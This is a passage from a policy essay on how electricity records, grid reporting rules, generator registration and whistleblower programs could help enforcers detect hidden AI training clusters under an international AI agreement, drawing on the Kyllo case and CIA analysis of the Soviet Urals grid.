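In an older case, investigators combined power records with other evidence. A federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis in his home in Florence, Oregon. Early on 16 January 1992, an agent pointed a thermal camera at the house from across the street and found parts of it warmer than the neighbouring homes. Agents then used informants' tips, the home's electricity records and the thermal images to obtain a search warrant, as PastPaperHero's *Kyllo v. United States* recounts, and found the plants when they searched the house.

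Unlike in Sacramento, police already had an informant's report of a large indoor growing operation at the address, and the electricity records and thermal scan supported it. Each clue had an innocent explanation, but together they were much more convincing than high electricity use alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Kyllo in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), with Scalia writing the majority opinion. The Court held that police need a warrant to use a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that they could otherwise get only by going inside, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Use Of Drug-Detection Technology Without Warrant Is Restricted*.

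The rule protects the home, so it would probably be a much smaller obstacle to a thermal scan of an industrial building. But the case shows that a court can reject an otherwise lawful search because investigators relied on unlawful evidence to justify it. An enforcer that used thermal images to justify inspecting a suspected cluster would need to know in advance that a court would accept them.

### The CIA and the Urals power grid

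The Soviet Union built secret nuclear cities deep in its forests and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. But the plants there needed enormous amounts of electricity. Gaseous diffusion, one method of enriching uranium, pumps a uranium gas through thousands of barriers, and a diffusion plant's output is proportional to the power it uses. CIA analysts therefore wanted to know how much electricity reached three sites in the Urals: a plutonium complex at Kyshtym, a uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura.

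The best clue was a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet weekly, of the control room for the Urals grid. Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once managed Boston's power flows, found it in August 1958. A diagram on the control room wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph did not include the whole diagram. *The Decryption of a Picture*, by Reeves's colleague Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how Reeves worked out what it showed after Lowenhaupt persuaded him to try.

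Reeves first recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm because its lines were connected as in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He then used press reports about new high-voltage lines to identify a substation near Sverdlovsk and, from there, a large power station in the south. The diagram had eight marks at that station, and British visitors had counted eight generators there in 1957. The marks therefore probably represented generators, and Reeves could count them at other stations.

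Reeves found another important clue in a book the Soviet authorities had published to celebrate 40 years of electric power in the Urals. It mentioned a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". He measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, well short of the city. The line was really meant to supply the uranium plant.

Other evidence filled the gaps. Cameras on balloons had photographed the strips of cleared forest under the power lines, and a less tightly cropped copy of the magazine picture showed a substation at Verkh Neyvinsk. Reeves counted 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returning prisoners of war, four accounts by visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs among the sources he used, though Lowenhaupt thought this count might be low. The work took about five months after Reeves recognised the first station.

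In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. He put Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, and the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 MW. That July an American U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites, but clouds hid Kyshtym. Detailed study of the photographs suggested that Reeves's figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10 percent too high, though this comparison relied on a better estimate rather than Soviet meter readings.

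### Would grid analysis find an AI cluster?

This is the most encouraging of the three cases for treaty partners who suspect a government, because the CIA succeeded without help from the electricity supplier. But the analysts were measuring electricity use at sites whose locations they already knew or suspected, which is easier than searching a country for unknown ones.

The method did produce one clue that could help in a search, because the diagram showed the three nuclear sites as large substations that no city needed. Someone looking for a hidden cluster today could likewise compare every large substation with nearby towns and factories and investigate any that seemed too big for them.

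An error this large makes smaller sites hard to detect. Fifteen percent of 1,000 MW is 150 MW, as much as the computing hardware of a 100,000-chip cluster uses. An analyst could measure a uranium plant as accurately as Reeves did and still miss a cluster that size on the same supply.

CIA economists tried another approach. They estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what ordinary customers used. Whatever remained might be going to the nuclear plants. Utilities use the same subtraction to catch electricity thieves. In a California case that the City of Sacramento cites, a utility put a meter on a pole outside a house and found that much more electricity went in than the customer paid for. Subtraction works well for one house because the utility can measure both the electricity supplied and the electricity billed.

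An analyst searching a whole region has to estimate its ordinary demand, and any error in that estimate looks like hidden demand. A 1961 photo-intelligence report released by the CIA put generating capacity in the Urals at about 6,500 MW. To detect a missing 150 MW in a region that size, analysts would need to know all other demand to within about 2 percent. A uranium plant using 1,000 MW would stand out much more.

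A cluster with its own generators would be even harder to find this way. Reeves concluded that the power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed solely to supply the nuclear sites, so it was similar in purpose to a private plant. But its electricity travelled 102 miles to Verkh Neyvinsk, along a line that newspapers had mentioned and that left a visible gap in the forest. If the generators stood beside the data center, an analyst would have no such line to follow and would have to look for the fuel supply or the plant itself.

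### Why the suppliers cooperated, or didn't

SMUD helped police for about a decade, although the law offered it no reward for reporting and no leniency for confessing to anything. Its lawyers argued that state law required it to help. Judging by the log, SMUD seems to have worked with police more closely than that argument implies. In July 2017, for example, an analyst sent police the lists for the south of the city, then asked an officer to resubmit the request form with wording that covered all the high users in those zip codes.

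One likely reason is that the unit handling these requests also looked for stolen electricity, which some cannabis growers use. Theft costs the utility money, so it had its own reason to catch growers. Reporting an honest customer by mistake cost it very little. A home at the 2,800 kilowatt-hour threshold pays $420 a month, assuming a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

In Xinjiang, power producers seem to have the opposite incentive. A producer earns nothing from electricity it cannot send elsewhere unless someone nearby uses it, and a Bitcoin mine will buy it at any hour. The producer therefore has good reason not to ask what the machines are for unless the government insists.

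A hidden AI cluster would probably be a customer of the second kind, because its owner could easily afford to pay for the electricity. A 150 MW cluster would bring its supplier as much money as about 24,000 of those Sacramento homes.

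## Which rules could make power suppliers report a hidden cluster?

Governments already collect a lot of information about large electricity users, but they do it to plan grids, divide costs and count energy use. Their reporting rules would put many big AI sites on an official list. However, most of these rules apply only to sites with a grid connection, and confidentiality terms could keep the list from anyone enforcing an AI agreement.

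The table shows the rules as of the start of December 2026. It converts each threshold into a number of H100 chips, assuming 1.5 kilowatts of hardware per chip, plus a fifth for cooling where the rule counts the whole site's power.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Threshold | H100s that fit below it | Off-grid sites covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 (law since 2025) | Customer to utility, then to ERCOT | 75 MW | 42,000 | Generally not |
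| PJM large-load registry (approved) | Utility to the registry | 50 MW | 28,000 | Apparently not |
| Form EIA-861 (change ordered by Congress) | Utility to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Unclear for data centers | Unclear | No |
| Form EIA-860 (in force) | Power plant owner to the EIA | 1 MW of generators | 560 | Apparently not |
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data center operator to the EIA | 1 MW of computing hardware | 670 | Apparently yes |
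| EU data center database (since 2024) | Data center operator to the EU | 0.5 MW of computing hardware | 330 | Yes |

In 100 days, a cluster just under the Texas threshold could do about 250 times as much training as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows for a single training run.

### Texas and the federal grid rules

Senate Bill 6 applies to anyone seeking a new or larger connection that would take a single Texas site above 75 MW, unless the state's utility commission sets a lower threshold. Under the version that a House committee approved, described in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the customer has to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, prove that it controls the site, and tell the utility about competing requests it has made elsewhere in Texas. It also has to describe any backup generators that could carry at least half the site's load, and the utility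 passes those details to ERCOT, the grid operator. None of these requirements covers what the computers will do. In March 2026 the commission published a draft rule to implement the standards, as Boldt reports in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

The bill also counts whoever takes over from the original applicant as a large customer. Someone who bought a recently connected bitcoin mine to hide AI chips in it would therefore inherit the seller's duties, but the buyer of an older mine could avoid them by staying within its existing connection.

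The confidentiality terms would hinder an enforcer, because the commission must forbid utilities to share what these customers submit with anyone except the commission and ERCOT. Customer data that ERCOT obtains is also exempt from the state's public-records law. A Texas utility that volunteered a customer's file to an AI enforcer might be breaking state rules, so an AI law would have to override them.

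Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, according to the American Public Power Association, though they may still have to register with the state commission.

In October 2025, the US Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider new rules for customers with loads above 20 MW. FERC sought comment on how quickly these customers can connect, who pays for upgrades and when the customers must cut their demand. In June 2026, it ordered the regional grid operators to reform their own procedures but did not impose one national set of terms (Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). Five of them filed plans in November, according to Patel's *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (2026).

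A registry comes closer to what an AI enforcer would need. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM, the largest eastern grid region, to list customers that use 50 MW or more. NERC has also proposed reliability standards for data centers that use at least 50 MW and take power at 100 kilovolts or above.

FERC's authority over such customers is limited. In October 2026, it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large loads that had not brought matching generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A national duty to report hidden clusters would have a firmer legal basis if Congress enacted it.

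FERC's rules for data centers built beside power stations don't cover off-grid plants either. In its June order to PJM, FERC (2026) repeated its definition of a "co-located load", which must be on the customer's side of a connection to PJM's network. A private plant with no such connection is outside the definition.

### Federal and European energy surveys

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). The act mostly concerns who pays for the grid, but it also requires utilities to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). The EIA, the government's energy statistics agency, has to change Form 861, which utilities use to report their sales. Every utility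 will then have to decide which of its customers are data centers. However, if the EIA asks only for total sales to data centers, the form might not reveal a hidden cluster.

Power plants report on a different form, EIA-860. Its instructions have long covered plants that have at least 1 MW of generators and a grid connection, either at the plant itself or at the facility around it. A plant would seem to be covered if its developer kept a small utility supply for the offices, but not if the site had no grid connection at all. EIA (2025) took comments on its electricity surveys until October 2025, so a revised form may treat off-grid plants differently.

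On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed a survey of data centers themselves, Form EIA-872. It would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing hardware, apparently regardless of its power source. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of 1,400 respondents and a total cost of about $1.16 million a year, or $827 each. The EIA's notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory, but the agency had told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its voluntary pilot studies were a way to find good questions for a mandatory survey. Those pilots covered Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies that run data centers.

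An annual survey would be slow to reveal a hidden cluster. The EIA plans to ask in 2027 about the previous year. If it keeps to that timing, a 100-day training run that began in January 2027 would end in April but not appear in survey answers until 2028.

Even then, the answers might not reach an enforcer. A 2018 statistical confidentiality law generally bars agencies from using a respondent's answers for anything except statistics, so the EIA would publish only totals. Congress could make an exception, but companies might then answer less frankly.

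The European Union has a lower threshold. Since 2024, it has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database. The duty doesn't depend on where the power comes from. The European Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The scheme exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, so a government could try to avoid reporting a hidden cluster by passing it off as a military facility.

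In *Information is Power* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require reports to the EIA that break down how each site uses its electricity. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make AI data centers above 50 MW report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

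All of these surveys of data centers rely on the operator to file, and the operator of a hidden cluster would not. The surveys would still be useful to an enforcer that also had the suppliers' records, because a large computing load that appears in a utility's records but in no operator's filing is worth inspecting.

### What researchers on AI agreements have proposed

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early account of energy monitoring, suggests that a government could obtain another country's grid data by espionage, or place devices to measure activity on the grid. The government could then estimate the computing done at a data center from the energy that reaches it. The paper compares this with how economists have checked China's reported growth against its energy use.

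An inspector could estimate a data center's computing from its energy use. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100 clusters, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, takes about 600,000 kilowatt-hours. A reading of 60 million kilowatt-hours would therefore imply enough computing for a run 100 times the limit. But the estimate depends on the chips, because some need two and a half times as much power as others for the same computing. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. They add that violators could evade them by masking the energy use or putting the data center inside a power plant.

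Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about power data, because they expect it to be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption when a state is trying to disguise the training. Temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples. Scher and Thiergart also warn about clusters divided into groups of about 5,000 chips. The Texas and PJM rules would miss these, because each group's hardware would draw only about 7.5 MW.

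Baker and colleagues rely more on people. Three of their six main ways to verify an agreement are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and intelligence work. These need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues have in mind the large workforce involved in AI, but a mechanic who services gas engines for a leasing company may not think of the job as AI work, so a whistleblower program would have to reach out to such people.

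The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also provides for challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site that nobody has declared. These inspections make a supplier's report useful, because the report can give an address but can't show what chips are inside.

### Asking about AI, and limiting secrecy agreements

A regulator could require every applicant for a large connection to state whether the site will hold AI chips and whether it will train models. Some utilities and grid operators already ask this, and NERC has recommended it. An applicant hiding a cluster could lie, but a law could make the false answer itself an offence. Prosecutors would then need to show only that the answer was false, which is easier than proving what the chips had computed. An engineer who saw racks of AI chips at a supposed cloud data center would also know that something was wrong without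 checking a list of declared clusters.

The answers could go to the regulator in confidence, as similar disclosures do in Texas, because developers may object that their AI plans are commercially sensitive. The owner of an existing site should have to answer again after a sale or change of use, since a bitcoin mine converted to AI may never need a new connection.

A ban on nondisclosure agreements in utility proceedings would mainly help residents and journalists, who could learn the customer's name before the regulator approved a contract. It would help enforcers less, since they can usually get the same information by legal demand. A narrower rule would let developers keep prices and designs private but void any clause that stops a person from reporting a suspected breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop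 people from reporting to it.

### A duty on utilities to report large loads

A utility that has done nothing wrong gains nothing from leniency, so an enforcer needs another way to get its evidence. The law could require utilities to report, just as it requires American banks to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Wasil and colleagues describe how one such bank report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million.

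Suspicion would be a poor trigger for reports from a utility, though, because orders for 150 MW are now routine and its staff seldom know what the computers do. A fixed threshold is simpler, and 5 MW would be a reasonable place to start. MLGW already treats 5 MW as a large load, and it is low enough to catch the 5,000-chip groups that worry Scher and Thiergart. The threshold would have to fall as chips become more efficient.

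AI clusters run day and night, but a rule that required reports only on large, flat loads would be easy to evade. Suppose it covered customers whose average use was at least 80 percent of their peak. A cluster could switch off enough chips each night to bring its average down to 79 percent and lose only about a fifth of its computing. Reporting every customer above the threshold, whether or not its load is flat, removes that option.

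Each report would give the address, the peak load, the customer and, if the customer is a landlord, the company that runs the computers. Utilities already have most of this information. If 10,000 sites qualified and each report cost as much as the EIA expects one response to its survey to cost, the total would be about $8 million a year.

Most sites on the list would be innocent factories and data centers. That is tolerable if the enforcer can rule out sites such as steelworks from their drawings and inspect only buildings full of computers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, which one team could inspect in less than a year at three visits a week. This is a much lighter burden than the Sacramento police placed on householders, and no home uses anywhere near 5 MW, the average use of about 4,000 households. After the Sacramento ruling, a legislature would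 still be wise to authorise the reports explicitly.

Companies can fairly object that a list of every large load, with addresses, would be valuable to competitors and saboteurs. The enforcer could keep the list confidential and give inspectors only the entries they need.

A duty to report also needs a penalty for silence, but not necessarily a severe one. In the earlier example of a 150 MW cluster and a $100 million penalty, silence stopped being profitable once the yearly chance of discovery passed 7.9 percent. An enforcer that audited one in ten utilities each year, comparing each utility's substations with its reports, would exceed that chance, because it could hardly miss a 150 MW connection in an audit.

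### Registration of large off-grid generators

Off-grid sites aren't customers of a utility, so no utility can report them. A government could instead require the owner of generators totalling more than 5 MW at one address to register them before starting them, and to say who uses the electricity.

The easiest rule to adopt would extend Form EIA-860 to power plants that aren't connected to the grid. The EIA publishes most of what plants report on that form, including the size and location of their generators, so foreign governments could compare the list with their own satellite photographs. But plants file the form only once a year, and turbines on trailers can be added within weeks. xAI appears to have added 24 at Southaven in 25 days, so owners should have to register turbines before starting them.

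Hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers own large backup generators, and registering all of them would add too many irrelevant entries to the list. Exempting generators that run less than 100 hours a year would leave out most of these, but not a generator that powers a 100-day training run, which needs 2,400 hours of power.

An obvious weakness is that a cheat would not register, but an unregistered plant would be illegal whatever it powered. An enforcer could act on a photograph of running turbines without first proving that there were AI chips nearby. The law could also forbid gas companies, fuel hauliers and maintenance firms to serve a plant without a registration number. An honest haulier could then simply check for the number, and one that delivered without it would have broken the law and so would have some reason to accept an offer of leniency.

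The register also has to cover grid-connected power stations, because Wasil and colleagues' second method of evasion is to put the data center inside one. Texas's review covers such arrangements only partly. Under the House committee's version of Senate Bill 6, ERCOT has 180 days to approve them, refuse them or set conditions. But the bill exempts a plant if the customer's parent company already held a majority of it at the start of 2025, so an AI developer could avoid review by using such a plant. A better rule would make every large plant report both how much power it generates and how much it sends to the grid. If a plant produced 1,000 MW and exported 850, someone would have to explain where the other 150 MW went.

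### Reports of turbine sales and leases

Registration depends on the plant's owner, who may be the one hiding the cluster. Turbine makers and leasing companies are usually separate businesses from the owner, and they know where they deliver. A government could require them to report the capacity, buyer and address of each delivery within a week, and require owners to report every later sale or move.

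American drug law similarly requires distributors to report orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency, the kind of order that exposed Dr Tate in the *Direct Sales* case. An AI enforcer could add up deliveries from all sellers, which a single seller could not do. If a cheat split an order for 36 engines among four makers, the enforcer would still see all 153 MW at one address. Reports would also arrive before the plant started running, whereas billing records and exhaust appear only afterwards.

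Reporting should cost sellers little, since they already need an address to deliver and service the machines. They would worry more about trade secrets, because a list of deliveries shows which developer is expanding, where, and how fast. Solaris, for example, took care not to name the company behind its Hatchbo contract. But an enforcer doesn't need prices, financing terms or performance data, and it could face criminal penalties for leaking the information it does collect. The developers with the most to lose from a leak probably have sites that are already on the public record through permits and photographs.

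Equipment that escapes the reports is a harder problem. Thousands of engines were in use before any such law, and dozens of companies make new ones, some in countries that might not join the agreement. Customs records could show imports, and the law could require owners to declare old machines when they sell them. Someone hiding a cluster could still gradually collect 10 MW of used engines. This rule would therefore work best for large turbines, which few companies make, and only moderately well for piston engines.

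### Protection and awards for staff

The first three rules produce no reports if a company decides to break them. A leasing company that gets a third of its business from one customer might take that risk, but its mechanics and control-room staff don't share the profit. A law that protects and pays workers who report could lead them to disclose a cluster their employer is hiding.

Wasil and colleagues use the SEC's whistleblower program as their model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million to settle charges that it had misused customers' money, and the three whistleblowers later shared $83 million, a fifth of that sum. On the same terms, a $100 million penalty for a hidden cluster would yield $10 million to $30 million, enough to replace a technician's lifetime earnings.

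Existing whistleblower protections leave gaps. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain employees of AI developers, but not the people who run the developers' generators. A new law should explicitly name contractors and temporary workers, because the crew at an off-grid plant may work for a leasing company or one of its subcontractors. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than staff may fear, because American law has since 2016 protected anyone who reveals one in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected breach of the law.

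Large awards could tempt people to make false accusations. The enforcer can limit this by paying only after an inspection confirms the cluster, so a false report earns the informant nothing, though the enforcer still has to make the visit. Informants who make honest mistakes should still be protected. If a technician can be fired for mistaking a bitcoin mine for an AI cluster, others will wait to report until they are certain, and most of them will never be certain.

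The awards cost nothing until a tip succeeds, but they work much less well when the government itself is breaking the treaty, because no penalty will be available to fund them and local law won't protect the informant. Treaty partners would have to pay from abroad and offer the informant's family somewhere safe to live. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a determined government could physically stop workers from contacting anyone. They suggest that inspectors hold regular interviews in person, so that workers don't have to make contact first. The treaty would have to let inspectors choose whom to interview, so that they could reach people who know about the power supply, such as staff at power stations and generator companies, as well as AI researchers. A government could still coach them beforehand, but it would have to coach every control-room shift that had seen the cluster's load.
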